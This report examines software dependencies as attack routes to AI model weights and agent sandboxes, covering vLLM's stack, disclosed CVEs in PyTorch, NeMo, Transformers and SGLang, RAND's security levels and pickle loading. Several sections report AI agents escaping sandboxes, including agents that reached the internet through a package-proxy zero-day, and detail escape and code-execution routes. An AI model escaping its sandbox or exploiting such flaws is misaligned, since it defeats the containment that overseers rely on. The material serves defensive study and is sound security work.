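# Software dependencies as an attack surface for AI model weights and agent sandboxes

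## What model weights and agent sandboxes depend on

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who copies them can run the model. Many AI developers also run agents, which are models that use tools to execute commands, browse the web or install software. Developers limit what an agent can reach by putting it in a sandbox, an environment that separates the code inside it from other machines and data.

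Most of the software that stores and runs the weights, and most of the software that makes up a sandbox, comes from people outside the AI company. Each piece is a dependency, meaning software by others that a system needs in order to run. Dependencies have their own dependencies, which are called transitive dependencies of the original system. The software supply chain is the people, code, build systems and registries through which all this software reaches a machine. A mistake or sabotage in that chain can expose the weights to an outsider or let an agent escape its sandbox.

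Hu, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Large Language Model Supply Chain*, mapped the dependencies among 13,486 packages for work with language models. They collected the packages from PyPI and NPM, the main public registries for Python and JavaScript, and found 28,704 links where one package needs another. Most clusters of linked packages have fewer than five members, but a few large clusters hold more than three quarters of all packages. The five most connected packages have an average of 1,207 dependents each, and more than 1,300 packages rely directly or indirectly on a single library, transformers. The map leaves out general-purpose tools, including most image and video decoders, so real systems have longer dependency chains than the map suggests.

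### From a request to the weights

An inference server is a program that loads model weights and uses them to answer requests. vLLM is a widely used open-source inference server, and its documentation is detailed enough to trace a request from the network to the graphics processors (GPUs) that run the model.

A web layer first receives the request over HTTP and checks its format. According to vLLM's *Architecture Overview*, a process called the API server does this. It also splits text into tokens, the units the model reads, and uses media parsers to load any image, audio or video in the request. These parsers decode media files into data a program can use. The API server passes the prepared input to the engine core, a process that schedules requests and hands the work to worker processes, one for each GPU. The workers load the weights and run the model. A deployment on one machine with four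 GPUs has six processes in all.

Model weights are stored as files on disk, and a model-file loader loads them into memory as objects. Some file formats contain little besides numbers, while others, such as Python's pickle, can run code during loading. The loader sits on top of GPU libraries such as PyTorch and Nvidia's CUDA, which do the arithmetic. A model with 405 billion parameters has roughly 810 gigabytes of weights, and vLLM can split them across 16 GPUs at about 50 gigabytes each. Each GPU then holds only part of the model, although the files on disk still contain all of it.

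All of these processes usually run in a container, a set of isolated processes that share the host machine's kernel. The kernel is the core of the operating system and controls the hardware and what each process may read. Operators start a container from an image, a package of the file system and software that the processes need. The standard start command in vLLM's *Using Docker* gives the container access to the host's folder of downloaded weights, its GPUs and its shared memory. The main image runs by default as root, the account with full administrative rights.

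Very little of this stack is vLLM's own code. CERN's *vllm 0.21.0* page lists vLLM's declared dependencies, which include FastAPI for the web layer, Pillow and OpenCV for images, gguf for one model file format, and about thirty others.

### One picture, followed down the stack

When a user sends an image to a model, vLLM's API server passes the file to a decoder in OpenCV. Some of OpenCV's decoding code comes from FFmpeg, a separate project, so FFmpeg is a transitive dependency of vLLM. Image formats are complicated, and their decoders are often written in languages that leave memory safety to the programmer. If a decoder allocates too little memory for an image, data from the file can overwrite neighbouring memory. In the worst case, the sender gains remote code execution, the ability to run code of their choice on someone else's machine over a network.

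Operating systems assign rights to processes, not to the libraries inside them, so a decoder can do whatever the API server can do. The API server runs in a separate process from the workers that load the weights, which normally keeps the decoder out of the workers' memory. But the API server and the workers share one container and, by default, one administrative account, and both can access the folder with the weights. Code that enters through the decoder can therefore read the weight files. vLLM's image also supports an account without administrative rights, which limits other damage, but the code can still read the weights if the API server's account can.

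A published case shows the first half of this path. According to *CVE-2026-22778 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), vLLM versions from 0.8.3 until the fix in 0.14.1 leaked information about the server's memory to anyone who sent an invalid image. The entry adds that an attacker could combine this leak, which doesn't give control by itself, with a memory flaw in an OpenCV/FFmpeg image decoder to achieve remote code execution. The entry does not mention weights or indicate that anyone stole a model this way; the step from running code to reading weights follows from how operators set up the container.

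### What an agent runs on

The model is at the top of the agent's stack. A surrounding program passes the model's instructions to tools and returns the results. OpenAI describes an example in its technical report on a July 2026 security incident. Each agent run got its own container with a command shell, Python, a browser and a way to install packages. OpenAI controlled the network boundary separately from the container, and the rules varied with the task. Some runs were meant to have no internet access, while others needed limited browsing or packages.

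How well a container confines an agent depends on three layers of software. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) groups escape methods by these layers. Orchestration software controls which containers run where and with what permissions. The runtime creates the containers, and the kernel isolates them. All containers on a host share one kernel, so a kernel flaw can let code in a container take over the host.

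A virtual machine removes that shared layer by running its own kernel, which is separated from the host by a hypervisor, a program that divides up the hardware. A microVM is a small virtual machine used for this kind of isolation. According to the trade publication The Stack, code that takes over a microVM's kernel still has to get through either the hypervisor interface, the program that manages the microVM, or the simulated storage and network devices. That makes escape much harder but still possible. Marchand and colleagues note that large inference providers typically use microVMs or comparable isolation, whereas much open-source agent software uses ordinary containers for speed and compatibility.

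Agents that write software also need packages, but direct access to public registries would open a path to the internet. A common solution is a package proxy, an internal server that fetches packages for machines without internet access. JFrog's *Remote Repositories*, part of the documentation for its product Artifactory, defines the company's version as "a caching proxy for a repository managed at a remote URL". According to JFrog's *How Remote Repositories Work*, when a developer requests a package, the proxy downloads it from the public registry and keeps a copy for the next person who requests it.

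The proxy must accept requests from inside the sandbox and send requests outside, so it handles egress (network traffic leaving an environment) and the agent is allowed to contact it. Isolating the agent more strongly doesn't fix a flaw in the proxy. In the July incident, OpenAI's agents reached the internet through a zero-day in Artifactory, a vulnerability that had no fix at the time.

### Reaching in and reaching out

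An outsider who wants the weights can at first only send a request, a model file that someone will load, or a package that someone will install. They have to get code running where the weights are readable and then, for a large model, move hundreds of gigabytes out of the network. Media parsers, model-file loaders and web layers matter most to this attack because they process input from outsiders.

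Marchand and colleagues stress that agent deployments grant code execution "by design", and in most of their test tasks the agent even has administrative rights within its container. An agent with this access would therefore gain little from exploiting a faulty image decoder in the same container. The flaws that matter are in the software between the agent and the rest of the world, namely the kernel, the runtime, the orchestration software and any service that the agent may contact.

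Escaping a sandbox can also help an agent reach the model weights. The agent may land on the developer's internal network, where servers often trust one another. vLLM's *Security* page warns that traffic between the machines of a deployment is insecure by default and belongs on an isolated network. Whether an escaped agent gets any closer to the weights depends on whether the operator has followed that advice.

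### Flaws, malicious packages and misconfigurations

A flaw is an accidental mistake in code, such as a decoder or a kernel, that an attacker can exploit and a corrected version removes. *Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) classified 529 publicly reported vulnerabilities in 77 open-source projects for language models and found that 81.5% were of traditional kinds, such as faulty access control. The rest arose from features particular to language models, such as the loading of model files. About two thirds of the reports came from one bug-bounty platform for AI software, so the proportions partly reflect what bounty hunters look for.

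A malicious dependency contains harmful code that someone added deliberately. An attacker may take over a maintainer's account, or publish a package under a name that resembles a popular one. Unlike a flaw, a malicious package requires the victim to remove it and replace every password and key it could have read. Prompt updating protects against known flaws but can deliver a malicious version sooner.

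In a misconfiguration, the software works as intended, but the operator has set it up to allow too much. The UK AI Security Institute's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* gives as common examples containers with excessive privileges and containers that can reach the container system's control interface. Defaults make misconfigurations harder to distinguish from flaws in the software. For example, a vLLM demonstration tool runs a model's code in a container, and vLLM's developers warn that the container has no network isolation unless the operator adds it.

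The distinction determines what the public catalogues contain. The main one is CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), an international program that assigns each publicly disclosed vulnerability an identifier, also called a CVE. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), general-purpose malicious code must not count as a vulnerability, but a legitimate product that someone has made malicious may count. Insecure default settings should count, though the organisation assigning the identifier may decline if the default is widely known and consistently documented. Documented changes that an authorised user makes to the defaults should not count. The number of CVEs therefore mostly reflects flaws and is a poor guide to how often malicious packages or bad settings cause harm.

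### How a flaw becomes public and gets fixed

The CVE Program's rules list the usual elements of disclosure but prescribe no single procedure. A finder reports the flaw privately to the supplier. Both keep it secret for an agreed period, called the embargo, while the supplier prepares a fix, and then they publish an advisory. An authorised organisation, often the supplier itself, assigns the CVE number. GitHub, which hosts vLLM's code, assigned the number for the vLLM leak. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026) page shows that GitHub reserved the number on 9 January 2026, and the entry in the national database dates from 2 February.

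Severity is usually given as a Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) score from 0 to 10. The vLLM leak has a score of 9.8. The score's components describe a low-complexity attack over the network that requires no account or user action and has a high impact on confidentiality, integrity and availability. That impact fits the leak combined with the decoder flaw much better than the leak alone. A CVSS score also doesn't reflect what an operator keeps on the machine, so the same 9.8 can apply to a test server and to one that holds valuable weights.

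Independent scoring of vulnerabilities has become rarer. CVE submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025, according to NIST (2026), the US standards institute that runs the national vulnerability database. Since 15 April 2026, NIST has added details only to vulnerabilities that meet its priority criteria. It also no longer routinely gives its own score when the organisation that assigned the CVE number has supplied one, so many scores now come from the software's supplier or whoever found the flaw.

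Fixes to transitive dependencies can be slow to reach the systems that need them. A repair in FFmpeg protects a vLLM server only after OpenCV's packagers include it, the operator's container image picks up the new package, and the operator restarts the server from that image. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (2025), which covers 52 open-source language models, reports that 75.8% have vulnerable dependencies in their configuration files. Listing a vulnerable version doesn't prove that a model can be attacked, since its code may never call the faulty function. The study also found that half of the vulnerabilities had existed for more than 56.2 months before disclosure. Until then, no operator could have patched them, and anyone who found one privately had a zero-day.

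### Kinds of public evidence

Threat analyses describe what an attacker with a given foothold could do, based on the system's design. Vulnerability disclosures show that a flaw existed, and sometimes that a researcher exploited it, but seldom whether anyone used it against a real target. Incident reports cover real attacks, but the affected companies often write them and choose what to include. In log reviews, developers or outside researchers search the records of past agent runs for behaviour that nobody noticed at the time, including sandbox failures that involved no software flaw. In controlled tests such as that of Marchand and colleagues, researchers place known weaknesses in a sandbox and count how often a model gets out. These tests measure what models can do under set conditions, not how often they do it in ordinary use.

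## Threat analyses: what a flawed dependency gives an attacker

The best-known threat analysis for model weights is *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024). It draws on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and lists 38 ways to steal weights in nine categories. Most of these methods have worked in a real attack on some digital system. The report includes others because most of the experts who commented thought them likely, or because several experts vouched for attacks that never became public.

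At least three of the nine categories involve dependencies: exploiting a flaw in ordinary software, whether or not a patch exists; exploiting or sabotaging the machine-learning software; and compromising a supplier whose code, equipment or services the developer uses. RAND expected machine-learning software to be more vulnerable than other software because the field is young, moves fast and relies on unaudited code. It judged that platforms such as PyTorch, TensorFlow and CUDA were "unlikely to be secure" because they have so many dependencies and are so flexible.

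How much a flaw helps an attacker depends on where the faulty component runs. RAND counts an attack as successful if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if several steps remain. Running code on a random company device with no useful permissions doesn't count. By this standard, a faulty image decoder matters a great deal in a container that can read the weights folder, but very little on a receptionist's laptop.

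RAND looked only at theft, but an attacker with write access to the weight files can also change them. *Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2026), from the industry coalition CoSAI, lists tampering during storage or transfer as a separate risk.

### Five levels, defined by the attacker

RAND sorted attackers into five groups by their resources and defined a security level (SL) for each group. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

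| Level | Attacker the system should withstand | What it adds on software supply | Independent layers of defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Check the reputation of important software before using it | None specified |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Review the security of vendors and suppliers | None specified |
| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders | Track all installed software; hold suppliers with access to the developer's own standard | 2 |
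| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state institutions | Run only approved applications; check how suppliers built all software, including its dependencies | 4 |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Use only software from in-house or extremely reliable sources | 8 |

Update deadlines also get shorter. A production system may take up to a month to receive an update at SL1 and 21 days at SL2, but SL3 allows only seven days for critical updates. But updates can't stop a zero-day, and RAND assumes that attackers sometimes have one from SL3 upwards, which is why it calls for independent layers. A layer counts as independent only if the security team believes it would hold even if all the others failed, and a system fails testing if any one of its layers does.

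SL4 is hard to reconcile with how most developers run models. RAND expected popular machine-learning platforms to fail a strict review and thought securing or replacing them would take "a very significant effort".

Limiting how much data can leave a server protects the weights even when a dependency fails. In one RAND example for SL3, a server that stores weights can send out at most 400 kilobytes an hour. At that rate, a thief would need about 58 years to copy a model with 405 billion parameters, even if it were reduced to four bits per parameter. At SL4, hardware enforces the limit, so a flaw in the server's software can't lift it. Some of RAND's experts thought such limits extremely useful, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work.

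The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but not on the top levels. Some thought SL3 would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND concluded that nobody could yet achieve SL5. In a May 2025 talk published by FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation, a co-lead of a project to develop SL5 guessed that most leading developers were somewhere between SL2 and SL3. No public data was available to check this guess.

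### The trusted computing base

The trusted computing base is the set of hardware and software that must all work correctly for a security guarantee to hold. A component is "trusted" if the guarantee relies on it, whether or not it is trustworthy. Anything outside the set can fail without breaking the guarantee.

Each guarantee has its own trusted computing base, the set of components it relies on. The guarantee that no outsider can read the weights on a vLLM server in the standard container relies on the kernel, the container runtime, the GPU software, the model-file loader, the API server and every media parser that the API server loads. If the operator moves the image decoder into a separate container that can't read the weights, the guarantee no longer relies on the decoder, provided that the barrier between the containers holds. The trusted computing base for the guarantee that an agent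 can't reach the internet includes the package proxy but not the image decoder inside the agent's own container, since the agent can already run code there.

The usual remedy is to use fewer dependencies, because nobody can thoroughly review hundreds of changing components. Under RAND's SL3, any code that touches the weights should use as little outside code as possible.

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) go much further in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft from the SL5 Task Force. The Task Force is a non-profit group that works with AI developers and wants SL5 to be an option by 2028 or 2029. Thiergart and colleagues plan for an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. Their design keeps the weights in "Weight Enclaves", isolated parts of a network that has no outside connections. An enclave contains only the software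 it needs and runs only tested, signed code. AI models run research experiments outside the enclaves. A physical limit on outgoing data is the last line of defence.

The draft also asks for AI chips that decrypt data internally and block access by the host machine, so that a flaw in the host's operating system would no longer expose the weights. Current products fall short of this. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, still rely on a protected area of the main processor to isolate memory, according to Thiergart and colleagues. Even in the proposed chips, the firmware (the chip's built-in control software) would stay in the trusted computing base, and anyone who could modify it could turn the other protections off. Signed code doesn't fully prevent leaks either, because an attacker may be able to combine permitted operations into one that leaks data.

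One drawback is that each enclave must fit in a single facility, which may rule out training one model across several sites. The data limit also works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs that researchers need, and the draft does not specify the exact limit.

### Illustration: 200 components

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a guarantee relies on 200 components, each with an independent 0.5% chance of containing an unknown flaw an attacker could use. The chance that none has such a flaw is 0.995^200, or about 37%, so the chance that at least one does is about 63%. With 20 components, the chance of at least one flaw would be just under 10%.

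In practice, some components are riskier than others. Suppose instead that ten complicated media parsers have an 8.1% chance each and the other 190 components 0.1% each, which leaves the average at 0.5%. The total barely changes, to about 64%, but removing the ten parsers cuts it to 17%. If components were equally risky, removing any ten would only cut it to 61%. So which components a developer removes matters much more than how many.

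Independence is the weaker assumption because components share libraries, programming languages and maintainers, so their flaws tend to occur together. In the extreme case where either all 200 components have a flaw or none does, the chance of at least one flaw is only 0.5%, but then all 200 fail at once. If flaws never occurred together, the chance would be 100%. The 63% estimate therefore falls within a range of 0.5% to 100%. A flaw also does no harm until someone finds it and can reach it.

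### Illustration: three barriers and a shared service

Suppose an attacker must get through three barriers. If each fails 10% of the time (again, an invented number) and the failures are independent, all three fail together 0.1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1).

A single service may be able to defeat all three barriers, such as a login system that controls the administrator accounts for each. If that service also fails 10% of the time, the overall failure rate rises to about 10.1%, and the three barriers together protect about as well as one. Even if the service fails only 1% of the time, the overall rate rises to 1.1%, eleven times the original figure.

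The same arithmetic shows why RAND's eight layers don't translate into a probability. If eight independent layers each failed 10% of the time, all eight would fail together once in 100 million attempts, which isn't believable for a real system. Well before the risk falls that low, nearly all of what remains comes from a shared administrator, supplier or kernel. The calculation also treats failures as accidents, but attackers look for shared weaknesses on purpose.

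Buying from different suppliers helps keep failures separate. Thiergart and colleagues require two encryption devices in series, from different manufacturers, on every connection between facilities. The US government guidance they build on warns that variety also adds complexity, which can lead to configuration mistakes.

### What developers have committed to

Only part of this analysis has reached public policy. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI came out on 10 July 2025 and is voluntary, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. It is meant to help developers comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), the security chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk, the most advanced ones. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that these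 providers must give their models and physical infrastructure "an adequate level of cybersecurity" throughout a model's life, to prevent theft and unauthorised access or release.

Which measures are adequate depends on a "Security Goal". ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists kinds of measures that may follow from this goal, including protecting unreleased model parameters, defending against insiders and making vulnerabilities harder to exploit. RAND's approach also starts with a goal and derives measures from it. But "adequate" is a much looser standard than a fixed number of independent layers or a seven-day deadline for critical updates.

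Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives a fairly specific account of a security programme that began in April 2026. The company says it reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights. It also says it set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default, made internal services verify each other's identity and retired some shared internal services. Retiring shared services should leave fewer single points that can defeat several barriers. Outsiders can't easily check how completely the company took these steps.

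The programme largely missed the environments where Anthropic and its partners test models. After models reached real systems from a misconfigured test environment, the company acknowledged that it had relied mostly on one layer of defence, the environment's configuration.

### When the agent can look for flaws

RAND's five groups of attackers are all human operations. A zero-day cost between $10,000 and $2.5 million in the markets RAND surveyed, and only well-resourced states were likely to have many at once. Sandbox designers could therefore assume that an agent would not find an unknown flaw in its own sandbox. That assumption failed in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents used a zero-day in their package proxy.

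In March, Thiergart and colleagues had already named misaligned models as a kind of insider threat. They expected defences against states to cover much of the problem and left specific measures to a later version. By the end of August, Anthropic was listing its own models hacking out of company systems as a risk alongside the theft of weights. In a follow-up essay for IFP, a US think tank, RAND's authors expect AI models to also make outside attackers with few resources increasingly capable. This would weaken the link between an attacker's budget and abilities that the five levels assume.

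The change affects both illustrations. Whether a flaw is usable depends on who is looking for it, so the 0.5% rises as models get better at finding flaws. An agent that can find several flaws may also get through several barriers in a row. RAND similarly argued that modest layers of defence that stop an attacker with two zero-days may not stop a state attacker with fifty.

Agents also get many attempts. Anthropic notes that developers run cybersecurity evaluations many thousands of times. If each run had an independent 0.1% chance of an escape, the chance of at least one escape in 1,000 runs would be 63%. Runs in the same sandbox aren't independent, because they share its flaws, and this lowers the figure. The figure rises if agents can pass on what they learn from one run to the next.

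Defenders can use the same ability. Anthropic now asks unreleased models to try to escape its sandboxes so that it can fix the weaknesses they find. Threat analysis alone can't show whether this testing finds flaws faster than agents or outside attackers do.

### Feasible routes and common routes

RAND's experts scored each route from 1 to 5 for each group of attackers. A score estimates how likely a single operation is to succeed against an average technology company with SL1 security. It doesn't measure how often attackers try the route, and they may rarely use a route that scores 5 if they have easier ones. The scores are rough summaries of expert opinion, and the experts were especially uncertain about attacks specific to AI.

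Records of known attacks are too incomplete to show how often attackers use each route. RAND cites Google's count of about 30 zero-days a year caught in use since 2014, and treats it as a minimum. Many of RAND's national security experts said the vast majority of attacks they knew of by well-resourced states had never become public. Threat analysis can therefore show a developer that an image decoder with access to the weights is a way in, but not whether attackers use it more often than a stolen password or a bribed employee.

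## Model files that run code when loaded: disclosed flaws and tests of the defences

A malicious model file is one of the most direct ways for an outsider to reach the weights, because in vLLM's standard container the workers that load the file can also read the stored weights. If opening the file runs its author's code, that code can read the weights without exploiting a second flaw. Developers are most at risk when they load other people's models, for instance for comparison, on machines that can also read their own weights.

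### Why loading a pickle file can run code

Deserialization means rebuilding a program's objects from a stored file. Pickle, Python's built-in format for this, became popular for saving models because it can handle almost any Python object. Besides numbers, a model in memory has layers, settings and other objects, each of a type that some library defines. Pickle saves all of this as a small program, a list of instructions for rebuilding the objects.

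When someone loads the file, Python follows the instructions one at a time. It keeps intermediate results on a stack, from which later instructions take their inputs, and the object on top at the end is the loaded model. Most instructions only create a number or text, or add items to a list. Others import a function named in the file and call it with inputs from the stack. Model libraries rely on these calls. For example, loading a tensor (an array of numbers that usually holds weights) may involve calling a library function that reads the numbers from disk.

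Pickle doesn't check whether a function named in a file has anything to do with models, so whoever writes the file can name Python functions that start other programs or delete files. These run during loading, before anyone has used the model, and with all the rights of the process that opened the file. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) dates public warnings about this to 2011. No update can remove the problem, because pickle is designed to call functions and couldn't restore the objects it was made for without doing so.

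Files without "pickle" in their names can carry the same risk. PyTorch, the main library for training models, wraps pickle data in its own file format. Some inference servers also use pickle to pass data between their processes.

### What safetensors leaves out

In September 2022, Hugging Face, which runs the largest public collection of AI models, released safetensors as an alternative. According to Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, a safetensors file can hold only weights and one block of descriptive data in JSON, a text format for structured data. The format has no instruction for importing or calling a function, so the file's author cannot choose what code runs when the loader copies the numbers into arrays.

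A bug in the loader could still cause harm, but a loader with so few operations is much easier to check than one that interprets programs. Kellas and colleagues regard the format as secure and cite independent audits. GGUF, introduced in August 2023 and widely used to run language models, also restricts files to fixed types of data.

Safetensors stores a model's weights but not its structure, so a library has to assemble the model from other files, usually a settings file that comes with the weights and sometimes Python code. An attacker who can't put code in the weights may be able to put it in these other files, which safetensors doesn't protect.

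### Weights-only loading in PyTorch

Since so many pickle files already exist, PyTorch also offers a restricted loader, called weights-only loading. It still follows the instructions in the file, but permits only a short list of functions normally needed to restore weights. PyTorch introduced it in version 1.13 and made it the default in version 2.6. Users can add functions to the list or turn the restriction off.

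The first serious failure affected PyTorch versions up to 2.5.1, in which a malicious file could run code even with weights-only loading turned on. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), an entry in Google's database of open-source vulnerabilities, gives the flaw a severity of 9.3 and lists the fixed version as 2.6.0, the release that also made weights-only loading the default. According to the finder's advisory, OSV's *GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6*, PyTorch's documentation described the option as safe, so people who had turned it on earlier were following official advice.

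A list of permitted functions also does not protect against a memory flaw in one of the permitted operations. Cherny (2026), writing for the network security company Cato Networks, describes such a case in *New Vulnerabilities in NVIDIA NeMo and Meta PyTorch Enable Full System Compromise*. Weights-only loading did not check sizes stated in a file, so a malicious file could make PyTorch read and write beyond the memory set aside for it. Cherny reported the flaw on 23 December 2025, and the PyTorch security team closed the report as out of scope on 29 January 2026.

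Two days before that, a very similar flaw had received an official record, MITRE's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026). It describes memory corruption during weights-only loading in PyTorch versions before 2.10.0, which could lead to code execution. The fuller advisory in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1856* (2026) gives a severity score of 8.8, includes a size mismatch among the causes and credits a researcher other than Cherny. This may be the flaw Cherny found, but neither Cherny nor the advisory links the two, and in April 2026 Cherny was still telling users to watch for patches. An operator should install 2.10.0 or later but can't be certain that it fixes Cherny's flaw.

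The fix has also been slow to reach some users. Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* page lists the PyTorch packages in two releases of the operating system as vulnerable. One of those packages is version 2.6.0, which fixes the first failure but not the second.

### Settings that name code

Nvidia's NeMo, a framework for building and adapting models, had a flaw in how it handled the settings file that a NeMo file bundles with the weights. According to *CVE-2025-23304* (MITRE, 2025), Nvidia's own record of the flaw, loading a file with malicious metadata could lead to code execution in all versions before 2.3.2.

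Unit 42, which discovered the flaw, traced it to how NeMo used Hydra, a configuration library that Meta maintains. Hydra creates the objects that a settings file names. NeMo needed it only for model components, but Hydra accepts other functions too, and NeMo didn't check the names first. As with pickle, the file names a function and a library calls it. The flaw had apparently existed since at least 2020. NeMo now checks the names in a file against a list of expected classes and modules.

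Unit 42 found the same mistake in two libraries that store their weights only as safetensors: Uni2TS, from Salesforce, and FlexTok, from Apple and the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne. The format had no flaw, but the libraries could still run an attacker's code, so a safe weight format doesn't by itself make loading a model safe. Both libraries have since added lists of permitted classes. In October 2025, Unit 42 counted more than a hundred Python libraries that models on Hugging Face use, almost 50 of which used Hydra in some way. Each library that uses Hydra has to restrict it correctly, though using it isn't a flaw in itself.

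A second NeMo flaw involved models that come with their own Python code. Hugging Face's Transformers library has a setting, off by default, that controls whether to run such code. Cherny found that several of NeMo's import functions always turned it on without a warning, so importing a malicious model ran its code. Nvidia's description in OSV's *CVE-2025-33236* (2026) refers only to "malicious data" that could cause code injection, and gives 2.6.1 as the fixed version. An operator who read only that description would not learn that the danger came from Hugging Face imports. Cherny reported the flaw in September 2025, more than five months before publication. A later advisory from the UAE Cyber Security Council covers another NeMo flaw, CVE-2026-24228, which involved deserialization and which Nvidia fixed in version 2.7.3.

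### A setting that failed in Transformers

The setting that NeMo overrode has also failed in Transformers itself, which many other packages rely on. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026), a malicious settings file could make Transformers download and run an attacker's code during an ordinary model load, even when the user had forbidden such code. The format of the weights made no difference because the problem was in the settings.

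Sources disagree about which systems were vulnerable. OSV lists every version before 5.3.0 as affected. SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code* (2026), citing the security company Pluto, limits the flaw to versions from 4.56.0 up to the fix, on systems with the optional kernels package. Pluto estimates 232 million downloads of the vulnerable versions. The number of vulnerable systems must be far smaller, because one system can download a package many times and many systems lack kernels.

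Hugging Face released the fix on 4 March 2026. It stops settings in a model from reaching the faulty code and requires the user's consent before Transformers loads outside code of this kind. The CVE record followed in late May and Pluto's public account in June. Operators who updated promptly were protected from this flaw months before either appeared. Those who wait for a CVE before updating were still running the vulnerable version until at least late May, although anyone could find the flaw by studying the fix.

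OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2290* describes another such flaw, in which the settings file for one particular type of model could override the user's refusal to run outside code.

### A chat template that runs code in SGLang

A chat template turns the list of messages in a chatbot conversation into the one continuous text that a language model reads. GGUF files can include a chat template. Templates are written in a small programming language, so a server has to limit what they can do.

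SGLang, an open-source inference server, didn't do this in its reranking function, which sorts documents by how relevant they are to a query. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates vulnerability reports, published the flaw as CVE-2026-5760 on 20 April 2026. If the operator loads a malicious GGUF file and a request then reaches the reranking function, the template can run code with the rights of the SGLang service. The flaw has a severity score of 9.8.

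CERT/CC received no reply from SGLang's maintainers, and its advisory, last updated on 27 April, reports no patch. A fix came two days later, according to Wiz's *CVE-2026-5760* page, and is part of version 0.5.11. The fix renders the templates in a restricted mode, as CERT/CC had recommended.

Other projects had already made the same kind of mistake. The Hacker News (2026) lists a template flaw from 2024 in llama-cpp-python, another library for running models, with a score of 9.7, and one that vLLM fixed in late 2025, with a score of 6.5. The restricted mode that would have protected SGLang was a standard feature of the template library it used.

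| Flaw | Software | Effect of loading a malicious model | Fixed in | Severity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-32434 | PyTorch | Runs code despite weights-only loading | 2.6.0 | 9.3 |
| CVE-2026-24747 | PyTorch | Corrupts memory despite weights-only loading | 2.10.0 | 8.8 |
| CVE-2025-23304 | NeMo | Runs code named in the settings | 2.3.2 | 7.8 or 9.8 |
| CVE-2025-33236 | NeMo | Runs code that comes with the model | 2.6.1 | 7.8 |
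| CVE-2026-4372 | Transformers | Downloads and runs code despite the user's refusal | 5.3.0 | 7.8 |
| CVE-2026-5760 | SGLang | Runs code in the chat template after a request | 0.5.11 | 9.8 |

The severity scores are a poor guide to which of these flaws is worst. They range from 7.8 to 9.8, even though every flaw requires someone to load a malicious model. The first NeMo flaw has both scores. Nvidia's 7.8 is based on an attacker who already has an account on the machine, whereas the 9.8 in OSV's *CVE-2025-23304* (2025) is based on an attack over the network without an account.

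Cherny recommends loading models in a sandbox and never loading untrusted ones on systems with production credentials. This advice covers all six flaws and flaws nobody has found yet. A signature on the model file would help less, because it shows who published the file, not whether loading it is safe.

### How common pickle still is

Kellas and colleagues counted file formats on Hugging Face at ten points over about two years. They included only repositories (the page and folder where a publisher keeps a model) with at least 1,000 downloads a month. In March 2025, 44.9% of the 16,661 repositories contained pickle files. Many of these also contained safetensors files, often because the publisher had converted a model and kept the old file. But repositories with only pickle models still had more than 400 million downloads a month, and they made up 29 of the 100 most downloaded.

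More recent models use pickle much less. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,023 repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, with a similar download threshold, and found pickle in 9.3%. The difference from the 44.9% that Kellas and colleagues found doesn't measure a fall across Hugging Face, because their sample included older repositories. *DITTO* also counted pickle more strictly, checking doubtful files individually and excluding 580 that turned out not to need it. The most likely explanation is that most publishers have switched to other formats for new models while the older files remain in use.

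Some well-known publishers use pickle even for new models. The second study's 929 repositories include some from OpenAI, Nvidia and IBM, and the most popular of the 929 has 7.2 million downloads a month. A developer that refused all pickle files would therefore lose access to some widely used models, unless it first converted them on an isolated machine.

### Tests of restricted loaders

A restricted loader can fail by letting a malicious file run code or by refusing a harmless one. Kellas and colleagues measured the second kind of failure for PyTorch's weights-only loading. They could analyse 1,426 of the 1,500 most popular repositories that had only pickle models. In 219 of these (15.4%), at least one model called a function that the loader doesn't permit. Those repositories had 79.6 million downloads in a month.

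When weights-only loading refuses a model, people work around the restriction and lose its protection. One model for finding names in English text, with over a million downloads, needs functions that weights-only loading forbids, so flair, the library that publishes it, turns the restriction off for its users. Hugging Face's scanner marks the model as suspicious. Kellas and colleagues had to read the library's source code to establish that the model was harmless, which few users would do for each model they download.

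The PickleBall loader replaces PyTorch's single list of permitted object types and functions with one for each library that produces models. It builds each list by analysing the library's source code to find what its models need. When someone loads a model, PickleBall blocks everything that isn't on the list for that model's library. This adds about 2.6% to the running time.

Kellas and colleagues tested PickleBall on 252 harmless models from Hugging Face and 84 malicious ones, some real and some made for research. It blocked all 84 and loaded 79.8% of the harmless models. PyTorch's weights-only loader loaded 22% fewer harmless models than PickleBall. Qin and colleagues point out that PickleBall failed on 36 of the 51 YOLO models, which recognise objects in images. That leaves 15 refusals among the other 201 models, or about 7%, so PickleBall's usefulness depends heavily on which models a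 developer needs.

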